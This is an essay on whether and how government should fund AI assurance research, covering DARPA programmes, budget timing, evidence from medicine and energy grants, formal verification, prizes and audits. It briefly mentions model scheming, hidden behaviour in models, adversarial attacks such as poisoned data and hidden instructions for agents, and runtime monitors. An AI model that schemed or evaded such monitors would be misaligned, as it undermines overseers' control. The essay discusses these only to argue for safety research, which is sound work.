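Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. For software, regulators instead look at how engineers designed and checked it, including whether they can trace the code to written requirements. Nobody can do this tracing for a neural network, because training sets its billions of internal numbers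 and no engineer chooses any of them to meet a particular requirement.

In medicine, the main difficulty is that a certificate applies to a particular version of a model, but the model may need regular updates to stay accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers describe certain changes in advance and then make them without applying again. This works for planned adjustments to a sepsis model, but less well for a product built on a general-purpose model that another company replaces every few months.

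Commercial incentives are weakest in defence, because there are few buyers and each may want something different. For example, an agent that handles both classified and unclassified files must never carry information from one to the other. DARPA also wants robustness tests that give consistent results and measure what they are supposed to, so that officials can defend a decision to certify a system. A developer with hundreds of millions of ordinary customers may not think this work is worth its engineers' time. The armed forces would benefit most, so it is reasonable for them to pay for it.

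### Problems that companies pay for themselves

Interpretability is the clearest case against the claim of neglect. It is one of AI Forge's main subjects, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had large teams on it for years. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about 90 times NIST's annual AI budget. Even if the talks were never serious, a company does not consider paying that much for something with no commercial use. Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes finding faults in training runs, which can save a developer a lot of money. The exception within interpretability is the search for a complete explanation of neural networks, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both scaled back.

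Companies also have strong reasons to train models to do what people want, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. These reasons extend to some unusual dangers, such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming. Public money is more useful for checking whether such training has worked than for developing more of it, since a developer may be too easily satisfied with its own results.

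Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent misuse, though it is less obvious because most victims of a biological attack would be outsiders. A company whose chatbot helped with such an attack would face public outrage and probably new laws. Since 2025 Anthropic has used separate filters on its strongest models to block help with biological weapons, even though the filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an outside evaluator. Fear of a scandal can evidently make a company protect people who aren't its customers if everyone would know whom to blame. People wouldn't know whom to blame for harm from several companies' agents or for most slow effects on users.

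### How strong is the neglect?

The grades below are judgements about companies' incentives and recent work, and they take no account of how important each problem is.

| Problem | Neglect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very rare catastrophic failures | Strong | Outsiders bear most of the loss, and better statistical methods would help every developer |
| Agents with different owners | Strong | Blame is unclear, and useful tests need rivals to cooperate |
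| Effects on people after release | Strong, except for accuracy | Companies gain little from the findings and may face lawsuits because of them |
| Causes of failures over many steps, without access to the model's internals | Partial | Customers want answers, but developers withhold some of the information needed |
| Poisoned data and provenance | Partial | Developers protect their own models but gain less from shared defences |
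| Comparable and independent tests | Partial | Companies have let testers in, but they choose the testers and keep back what rivals could use |
| Certification | Partial; strong for some defence needs | Sellers pay for the certificates they need, but not for general methods |
| Interpretability | Weak, except for the search for a complete explanation | It helps developers find faults and monitor models |
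| Alignment training | Weak | It makes products better |
| Defence against misuse | Weak | A scandal would be costly and easy to trace to one company |

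## Does government follow industry in AI research?

Government follows industry in building AI, because companies now produce almost all of the most capable models. It is less clear that government follows industry in deciding what to study. US defence agencies often took up techniques after academics had made them popular, but DARPA was also funding research on explaining, verifying and defending AI systems years before ChatGPT was released. Public funding is also slow to arrive, which matters much more for some kinds of research than others.

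### Companies build the most capable models

The US government has invested in AI through DARPA since the 1960s, according to FedScoop's *DARPA's Matthew Turek on tackling cyber threats with AI language models*. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes the Defense Department as arguably AI's first major investor.

Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S* reported that by 2018 private investors supplied the large majority of US funding for AI. Will Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Axios that deep, long-term research had always been the government's job. Private investors typically wanted results in about three years, which Carter thought was too short for meaningful advances in AI. He expected them to fund quick new uses of existing methods.

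Carter was badly wrong about capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (92%), universities produced one, and five were collaborations between the two. The research group Epoch AI decides which models are notable, so the list isn't a census, but no reasonable change to its criteria would close the gap. Carter's worry may still be justified for assurance research that takes many years to pay off.

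The government fell behind mainly because companies sped up. In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) counted 19,459 federal grants for AI research from 2017 to May 2023. Agencies awarded about 3,200 a year, and AI's share of all research grants stayed at 8 or 9% while private investment boomed. Companies received 23% of the AI grants, compared with 6% of grants in other fields. Of the companies whose size Schoeberl and Dohmen could find, 78% had 100 employees or fewer.

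Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI research has moved decisively from universities to private laboratories, which have better access to data, computing power and engineers. But people no longer move only towards companies. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report. Some senior staff have also left companies for Britain's AI Security Institute. However, a researcher who leaves a company for a university usually loses access to the company's chips and unreleased models.

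Computing power is harder for public bodies to match. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Stanford HAI attributes this growth to the largest cloud companies and to demand for training and running frontier models.

Access to the models has also narrowed. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and released it as open source for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. This loss of access may matter more for assurance research than the number of models each side builds, because outsiders without the code can't repeat the training to find out where a fault came from.

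### What defence agencies asked researchers to study

A government could lag far behind companies in building models and still choose its own research questions. Widder and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on how US defence agencies choose theirs. They studied solicitations, in which an agency describes research it wants to fund and invites proposals.

They began with 46,175 solicitations from the federal grants website and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. Keeping only the PDFs left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, which revealed programmes that agencies repeat every year or so, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They also read selected documents closely, mainly from three recurring basic-research programmes and from DARPA's solicitations for battlefield AI.

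Widder and colleagues conclude that agencies and academics enlist each other. Agencies draw academics towards military problems. For example, the 2024 call for a faculty fellowship defined basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but required the research to relate to long-term national security needs. Applicants therefore have a reason to think about military uses even when their research is nominally basic.

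Academic fashions also affect how agencies describe their problems. In 2013, officials revising a call for social science changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm that was popular at the time. Control theory was prominent in one programme in the late 2000s, but network science replaced it around 2012. AI later spread into calls on mathematics, materials and neuroscience. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. Later calls were for interfaces that would connect soldiers with AI systems.

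Widder and colleagues write that techniques appeared in the calls shortly after becoming prominent in academic research, but some of their examples suggest a longer delay. A 2017 call asked for deep learning, five years after its breakthrough in image recognition. A 2024 call focused on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete. Researchers had introduced these ten years earlier.

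Defence officials were also slow to trust deep learning. In 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it. Their attitude changed around 2020, when officials argued for machine learning in one call by citing the success of self-driving cars on US roads. Companies were still only running trials in limited areas, so the officials seem to have assumed that the industry had already achieved what it promised. Yet in the same call they warned that tiny changes in operating conditions could make deep learning fail. The agencies followed researchers towards the technique but continued to question its reliability.

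The study by Widder and colleagues is limited evidence that industry sets the government's agenda. It covers what agencies asked for, not which projects they funded, and the researchers chose documents to illustrate an argument against the military's influence on universities. Its evidence that agencies respond to academics is also clearer than its evidence that they respond to companies. AI Forge is better evidence of company influence because frontier developers helped define its research problems.

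### Three assurance programmes from before ChatGPT

DARPA started three large programmes on the reliability of machine learning between 2017 and 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so DARPA can't have been reacting to the commercial boom in chatbots.

**Explainable AI**, a DARPA program, ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA wanted people who rely on an AI system, such as intelligence analysts, to understand its recommendations and know when to trust them. Eleven teams developed explanation methods, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The teams tested their ideas on about 12,700 people and released a public collection of software and papers.

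Matt Turek, who ran the XAI programme in its later years, reported in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that people preferred AI that explained its decisions. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and people did worse if an explanation took too much effort to interpret. In one study with GE Healthcare, radiologists saw past cases that software had selected to explain how a model detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the model's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Understanding the model in this way could help a doctor know when to overrule it, though it doesn't make the doctor better at diagnosis.

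The findings about people probably apply to today's models, because they depend more on how people use explanations than on how a model works. The technical methods are harder to transfer. One method compared the parts of an image behind a prediction with the evidence the model had used in training, and corrected some of the model's mistakes, raising its accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3% to 85.0%. Such a method does little about the fluent but false explanations that language models can write, which are more dangerous because people prefer AI that explains itself.

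In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on assurance for machines that learn, such as drones and driverless cars (DARPA 2017). Existing methods of assurance assumed that a system would stop learning once it was in use. DARPA wanted assurance that continued as the system changed. The programme was still running in 2022, judging by *Assured Autonomy* (DOT&E 2022), a project description by the Pentagon's testing office.

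One team, led by industry and university researchers, describes its methods on its website, Assured Autonomy. They include contracts between the components of a system, monitors that check it in operation, and assurance cases that a computer can check. Suppose a neural network uses a camera to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway:

1. The network's contract requires its estimate to be within two metres of the true position.
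2. The steering software's contract guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway as long as the estimate is that accurate.
3. If both contracts hold, the aircraft stays on the runway.
4. A monitor looks for signs that the estimate is unreliable and, if it finds any, hands control to a simpler system.

Engineers can prove the second step using conventional methods. But a neural network may violate its contract in conditions that nobody tested, and the monitor limits the damage if that happens.

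Briefing charts also titled *Assured Autonomy* list a toolbox, a competition for software that verifies neural networks and a new community of researchers among the programme's results. Proofs about a small network that steers an aircraft don't readily extend to a frontier language model, partly because the language model is much larger and partly because nobody can express "gives good medical advice" as a numerical limit, such as two metres. The monitors apply more easily to AI agents, because conventional software can check some of their actions. For example, it can stop an agent from spending more than $500 without approval, even if nobody understands why the agent tried to.

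GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) was a DARPA programme to defend machine-learning systems against attacks designed to deceive them. When DARPA announced it in February 2019, researchers had already altered a stop sign so that a machine-learning system read it as a 45 mph speed limit (DARPA, 2019). Most defences worked only against the attack they were designed for, and DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack. Intel led one four-year GARD project with Georgia Tech (Intel, 2020).

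The programme was due to end in fiscal year 2024, for which the Pentagon requested $10 million, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). By then DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them for the armed forces. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four results that other researchers can also use:

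- Armory, a platform for repeating tests of a defence under realistic conditions.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences.
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing whether printed patches can fool software that recognises objects.
- Practice material from Google, with sample defences that represent common approaches.

Much of this work concerned images. A sticker that makes a computer mistake a tank for a school bus is a different problem from a web page with hidden instructions for an AI agent. Some of the toolbox covers attacks that matter for both image classifiers and language models, including poisoned training data and attempts to copy a model by querying it. Repeatable tests are equally necessary for both. But GARD didn't solve the general problem, since AI Forge is again asking for defences that keep working when attackers adapt.

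These programmes are good evidence that government can take up assurance problems early, though other researchers had identified the problems first. Researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defences before GARD, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox began outside the programme, which then improved it (DARPA, 2021). Companies also did part of the research, with Google, IBM and Intel working on GARD and Collins Aerospace on Assured Autonomy. DARPA led mostly by paying for organised research and shared tests before many customers wanted them. In interpretability, companies such as Anthropic have since taken the lead, and they can study the inner workings of frontier models that most public researchers can't see.

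### Fourteen months from priorities to money

The federal budget cycle makes it hard for agencies to keep up with industry. Kratsios and Vought issued the White House's research priorities for fiscal year 2028 on 21 July 2026. That budget year starts on 1 October 2027, more than 14 months later. The table gives estimates of how much would change in that time if developers kept releasing notable models at the 2025 rate and computing capacity kept growing as it has since 2022.

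| Change over 437 days | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Notable models from OpenAI | 23 |
| Notable models from Google | 14 |
| Notable models from all developers | 114 |
| Growth in the world's AI computing capacity | About fourfold |

Results take even longer. Even if Congress provides the money on time, which it often doesn't, the first results would arrive in April 2029, more than 32 months after the memo. This assumes that an agency takes six months to choose projects and that each project lasts a year.

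Some steps are fast. The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave agencies 90 days to submit plans for changing how they fund research. Agencies can also start sooner if they already have flexible money. AI Forge, for example, went from a proposal in the AI Action Plan to a published list of problems in less than 11 months.

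How much the delay matters depends on the research. A study of one model's weaknesses may be out of date before the money arrives, while a better method for estimating rare failures would be useful for many generations of models. The complaint behind GARD in 2019, that defences work only against known attacks, is still serious in 2026. A 14-month delay would therefore have done little to make the problem irrelevant, though it would have left people unprotected for longer.

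DARPA has tried to become faster by running shorter programmes. In 2023, officials in its information office described a plan to start with the smallest project that could test an idea and invest more if it worked. DARPA also said it would stop a programme if outside progress overtook it. This approach reduces the risk of spending four years on an obsolete problem, but it gives up some of the patience that was supposed to distinguish government from private investors. The Explainable AI programme lasted four years, while AI Forge projects last one, and Carter had thought even three years too short.

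### When following industry makes sense

A government may choose to stay behind companies in AI capability. DARPA officials said in 2023 that they tried to work on problems "that industry isn't going to do tomorrow". For example, they didn't plan to build models that combine text with images and sound, because companies would do that anyway. They were considering systems that handle information at several levels of secrecy, which the military might need more than companies. Kratsios and Vought take the same approach to AI for science.

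This approach saves money only if officials can predict what companies will do, and their record is mixed. They were right about models that combine text, images and sound. But they thought progress at the frontier was slowing slightly, which gave them "a little bit of breathing space". They doubted that companies would care much about the quality of AI-written code, and were considering research on having AI write code together with proofs that the code works. Anthropic's project to verify software with AI suggests that at least one company does care about that quality.

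Funding the sepsis company's Project A when a company would have done the work anyway would waste at most $10 million, but if the project were left to companies that never did it, society would lose a net benefit of $40 million. A funder should therefore accept some duplication in research with large benefits to outsiders.

Dependence on companies is a more serious problem than duplication. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to give competitors in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge access to computing. The competitors used AI to find and repair software flaws, and DARPA officials liked the arrangement because competitors could use better models as soon as they appeared. This is a sensible way to use AI for a public purpose, but it works less well when the research is about the companies' own models, because a company can then decide which weaknesses outsiders can study.

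Companies can also influence the agenda when an agency consults them, as DARPA did for AI Forge. An agency can ask companies what they are already working on without letting them decide which of the remaining problems matter most. Hospitals, soldiers and people who never bought the companies' products have a better claim to help decide that.

Government's most promising role is to follow industry in capability research and lead in assurance research. DARPA's early programmes show that it can do this, at least when researchers can build or obtain the systems they need. Chesterman and Loy similarly recommend that universities stop competing at the technological frontier and concentrate on judging whether knowledge is reliable. Aviation regulators can set safety standards for airliners without building them, but they can also demand an aircraft's design records. Most publicly funded researchers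 who study frontier models have to work with whatever the developers choose to release.

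## Can public money change what gets researched?

Studies of medicine and clean energy suggest that public money can lead to research that companies would not otherwise have done, although much depends on who receives it. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of AI assurance. The nearest equivalent is the history of formal verification, where governments paid for the hardest early work and companies entered the field after AI made it cheaper.

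### Evidence from medicine and energy

Agencies try to fund the most promising research, so the research they fund would probably do better than other research even if the money made no difference. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used NIH's funding rules to avoid this problem. Expert panels score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are nearly equal in quality, so luck largely decides which of them get money.

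Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to about 2.7 more private patents, or one for every two or three grants. For 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year, they calculated how many more grants than expected each had won, and compared this with the patents that companies later obtained. For example, if ten applications on how cancer cells send signals rank close to the cancer institute's cut-off, about five should succeed. If seven do, that area has won two more grants than expected.

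Crowding out happens when public money replaces private spending. If companies had cut their own research when NIH did more, the total number of company patents in related areas would have stayed the same. Instead it rose by 2.7, slightly more than the 2.3 patents that cited NIH-funded work.

ARI cites the NIH example to argue for public spending on assurance, saying that NIH increased patents without crowding out private investment. That claim is a little too strong, because the margin of error on the 2.7 estimate runs from about zero to just over five, and patents could have risen even if companies spent less, for example because NIH had trained their researchers. Ouellette (2018), in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, says more carefully that there was no measurable crowding out, and that the true return to society could be much higher or lower than the estimates.

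In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) made a similar comparison for small firms that applied to the US Energy Department for research grants. Officials had ranked the applicants, so she could compare firms just above the cut-off with those just below it. The data in Howell (2019) run from 1995 to 2013. A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. According to the National Academies, it also increased the firm's patents, weighted by how often others cited them, by at least 30%.

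In 2012 the department spent $38 million on 257 of these first grants. If they all had the average effect, the department paid about $1.6 million for each additional firm that attracted venture capital. The follow-up grants, of about $1 million each, had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in patents, according to Howell's summary in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of the firms that won a first grant never applied for a second, and those that did apply tended to have weaker prospects.

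These results are encouraging for assurance research but hard to apply to it. Drug companies profit from research mainly through patents, so patents are a reasonable measure of their research. When an AI company adopts a better test, there is usually no patent to count. Howell's slides for the National Academies also show a larger effect for hardware firms than for software firms. However, Cohen et al. (2026) describe the Energy Department's grants as support for technologies with thin private markets, high technical uncertainty and long development times. Much assurance research also fits that description.

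Howell's results help to answer the objection that public money for assurance subsidises rich companies, because the grants did most for young firms and firms short of cash. A small grant to a start-up that tests AI models may therefore lead to new research, while the same grant to a frontier developer would probably replace money it already had. Developers will still benefit from the methods that universities publish, but others, such as hospitals, can use them too. A government could also ask developers for something in return, such as access to their models.

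### Who paid for verified software

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other software on a computer can do. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre funded mainly by government, completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's code did what its specification required. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for only 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

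DARPA funded the next step through HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which Kathleen Fisher led before she moved to ARIA. The programme began in 2012 and put seL4 and other verified software into vehicles, including a small drone and a Boeing helicopter. DARPA's testers were given control of one part of the helicopter's computer and still couldn't reach the flight controls. But proofs still cost far too much for most software.

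Companies then made proofs cheaper to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that many programs share). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports proofs totalling 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, although the seL4 proof establishes much more about each line of code.

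| Step | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | Mainly the Australian government | A proof that a small kernel meets its full specification |
| HACMS, from 2012 | DARPA | Verified software that withstood attacks on real vehicles |
| Proofs for 123 libraries, October 2026 | Anthropic and Theorem, presumably | Proofs that certain uses of the libraries can't crash |
| A proof for an x86 program, October 2026 | Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12, presumably | A proof about a complete program on the most common type of PC processor |

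AI is well suited to writing proofs because people don't have to trust it to get them right. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that people can verify separately, rejects any invalid proof, and the AI then has to try again. AI has changed formal verification quickly. In May 2026, Yao (2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most software in use in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. By November, Keles (2026) thought AI had made formal verification mainstream, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

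Public money came first, but that doesn't mean it caused what followed. Proofs now take little work because companies built better models, which they did for other reasons. Still, Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, a proof language that France's public computing institute, Inria, has developed since the 1980s. Without such tools, Anthropic and Theorem would have had to build their own first. Claude's proofs came 17 years after the seL4 proof, so a funder that expected commercial results within two or three years would have given up long before then.

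### What the proofs don't cover

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 specific ways of running code from the libraries, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They show that the program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own built-in checks. They assume that the computer behaves like a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. RISC-V is much less common than x86, the design Zellic and V12 chose, but Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) notes that x86 is harder to model.

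A hospital could use such a proof to rule out a crash when its software opens a damaged file of lab results. But the software might still attach a result to the wrong patient without crashing. Like most of ARIA's cybersecurity work, the proofs also don't address how the AI that wrote them behaves.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hardest part of verification is now deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but ARIA's plan recognises the same problem. This suggests that public money could still help with writing specifications. A company will pay to verify its own product, but a good specification for handling patient records would help every supplier, so no single supplier has much reason to write it.

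Like ARIA's toolkit, this kind of research may also help companies train more capable models. Funders can't easily prevent such side effects. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, more than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had meant to study. Economists normally count this as a benefit, but it is a mixed one for a funder that wants assurance to catch up with capability. Such a funder could favour subjects of little use in training, such as the statistics of rare failures. Avoiding everything that helps capability would be a mistake, because Anthropic also reports that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and better proofs protect against that.

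### Prizes and the bills in Congress

The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) would have the Department of Homeland Security run two sets of prize competitions, one on interpretability and one on adversarial robustness. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025. The Senate had taken no further action by May 2026, according to AIP's tracker of science bills.

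Representative August Pfluger introduced a House version in September 2026. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026) reports that the bill would provide $10 million over five years, and describes this as "some of the first significant federal funding" for the basic science of AI security. That description leaves out DARPA's programmes of the late 2010s and NSF's $20 million programme of 2023. If the two subjects shared the money equally, each would get $1 million a year, less than AI Forge can pay a single team.

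Prizes suit robustness research better than interpretability research. The department could offer to pay for any defence that keeps a model working through three months of attacks by professionals, and the winners would be clear to everyone. It is much harder to judge whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is true, so an interpretability prize might go to the most convincing explanation even if it is wrong. One solution would be to plant faults in several models and reward the teams that find them.

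Prize money also arrives after the work is done, which is a problem for a university or start-up that has no money to begin. Howell's results suggest that early cash matters a great deal to small firms. Kratsios and Vought, in their FY2028 memo on research priorities, recommend "fast grants" for exploratory work, with applications of a few pages and decisions in under a month. A fast grant could pay for a first attempt at a prize. Kratsios and Vought also suggest combining prizes with promises to buy the winning technology, which would help most where the government is the main customer.

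Another objection is that defence agencies will neglect civilian problems. In 2025 Senator Brian Schatz proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense*. It would have required DARPA to study how to detect hidden behaviour in AI models and to share the results with other scientists unless secrecy or national security prevented it. Sharing results would help civilians with problems they have in common with the armed forces. For example, a bank could use a method for finding hidden faults. But a civilian agency would have to pay for research into purely civilian problems, such as whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier.

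Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) is broader and includes research prizes, a shared national computing service for researchers, and grants for research on generative AI in health care. It would also put CAISI into law and authorise $10 million for it in FY2027. That is slightly less than CAISI has now and well under half of what the president requested, so the bill would do more to make the centre permanent than to expand it.

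### Purchasing, computing and access

Government purchasing can change research without a research budget. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to use their buying power to get makers of laboratory instruments to adopt open interfaces and standard data formats. An agency could do the same with AI agents by buying only those that keep complete records in a standard format. Suppliers would then have to work out how to produce such records, and investigators could use the records to trace failures. Purchasing rules work less well for problems that no supplier can solve yet, since companies may decline to bid or promise more than they can deliver.

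Shared computing, like AI Forge's credits, doesn't let researchers see inside frontier models. Lieu's bill would not let CAISI require companies to share data, and it would bar government agencies from using what a company shared to regulate it. That protection may make companies more willing to cooperate, but they would still decide what outsiders can study.

Kratsios and Vought want federal computing to offer services that are hard to buy commercially, including highly secure data centres for sensitive research. Although they propose these centres for other purposes, a developer could place a model in one and let outside researchers examine its internal workings there, with less risk that someone would steal it. This would probably do more for interpretability research than spending the same amount on ordinary grants.

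### Audit rules as a source of demand

Rules can make companies pay for assurance themselves. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the audits start in 2028. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September.

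These audits will create steady demand in a market that has had little of it. An auditor with several large clients can afford to develop better methods, which may bring in more work. But a company that only needs to pass an audit has no reason to choose the most demanding auditor. If the rules don't specify what an audit has to show, auditors could compete by making their audits easier to pass.

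Under the accord, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors will therefore have to agree on their work before they know what standards apply. Illinois has left more time. Research that begins now could produce some usable audit methods before 2028, so this is a good time to spend public money on them.

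The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund independent evaluators. This would address the worst conflict of interest, in which a company chooses and pays its own evaluators. The clearinghouse could collect fees from developers, assign an evaluator to each, and spend part of the fees on methods that every evaluator needs, much as US car insurers jointly pay for crash research.

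### When companies share the cost

Companies sometimes help pay for public research programmes. In 2019, NSF and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for university research on fairness in AI. At the time, researchers were criticising Amazon's facial recognition software for making more mistakes with darker-skinned women. NSF said that Amazon would have no part in choosing which projects received grants. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* that the company still had ways to promote the projects that suited it.

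NSF's rule dealt with the most direct kind of influence, but not with applicants who avoided awkward subjects because they hoped for a job or another grant from Amazon. The programme may still have been worthwhile. Unfair decisions mostly hurt people who aren't the software company's customers, so companies have weak reasons to pay for the research on their own. Amazon's contribution also doubled what NSF could spend.

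Kratsios and Vought are much more enthusiastic about sharing costs. They argue that outside money "signals market validation", and they want agencies to use funders' expertise and networks to find good projects. That gives companies more influence than NSF gave Amazon. It also conflicts with additionality, because if companies will help pay for a project that they expect to profit from, they are more likely to have done it without the government.

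Philanthropic money has less of this problem. Company money is safest when it goes into a common fund, the companies have no say over individual grants, and the fund could continue if one company left.

### Gap maps

The gap maps that Kratsios and Vought recommend, which set an agency's grants against the unsolved problems in its field, are meant to stop agencies from relying mainly on what they funded before. A map would also show where several teams are doing the same thing, and help the agency choose a form of funding to suit each gap. A map for AI assurance might start with these five problems:

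| Problem | Research now | What a public funder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating very rare failures | A CIFAR project and little from companies | Give long grants to statisticians |
| Harm from several companies' agents | A small CIFAR project and some work at Google DeepMind | Build a shared test site and persuade companies to use it |
| Effects of chatbots on their users | A few company studies | Fund large trials and negotiate access to records of use |
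| Defences against attackers who adapt | AI Forge and a lot of company work | Offer a prize for a defence that survives a long attack |
| Proofs about ordinary software | ARIA and fast-growing company work | Pay for shared specifications and leave most of the proofs to companies |

Companies keep much of their information secret, which limits how accurate the map can be. Agencies can also draw a map without acting on it. Only agencies that spend at least $3 billion a year on research had to send the White House a plan for adopting these practices. NIST's whole budget is smaller than that, so it did not have to send one, although it probably knows more than any other civilian agency about the gaps in AI measurement.

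Kratsios and Vought also want agencies to track applicants who narrowly missed funding. Researchers could then repeat Azoulay's and Howell's comparisons for assurance. AI Forge makes too few awards for a useful study, but Britain's Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist. In two years, someone could ask the other 41 teams whether they had done the research anyway. With so few projects, the study could reliably detect only a large difference between the two groups, of about 28 percentage points or more. But if most of the 41 teams had found other money and gone ahead, the fund would have added much less than its supporters hoped.
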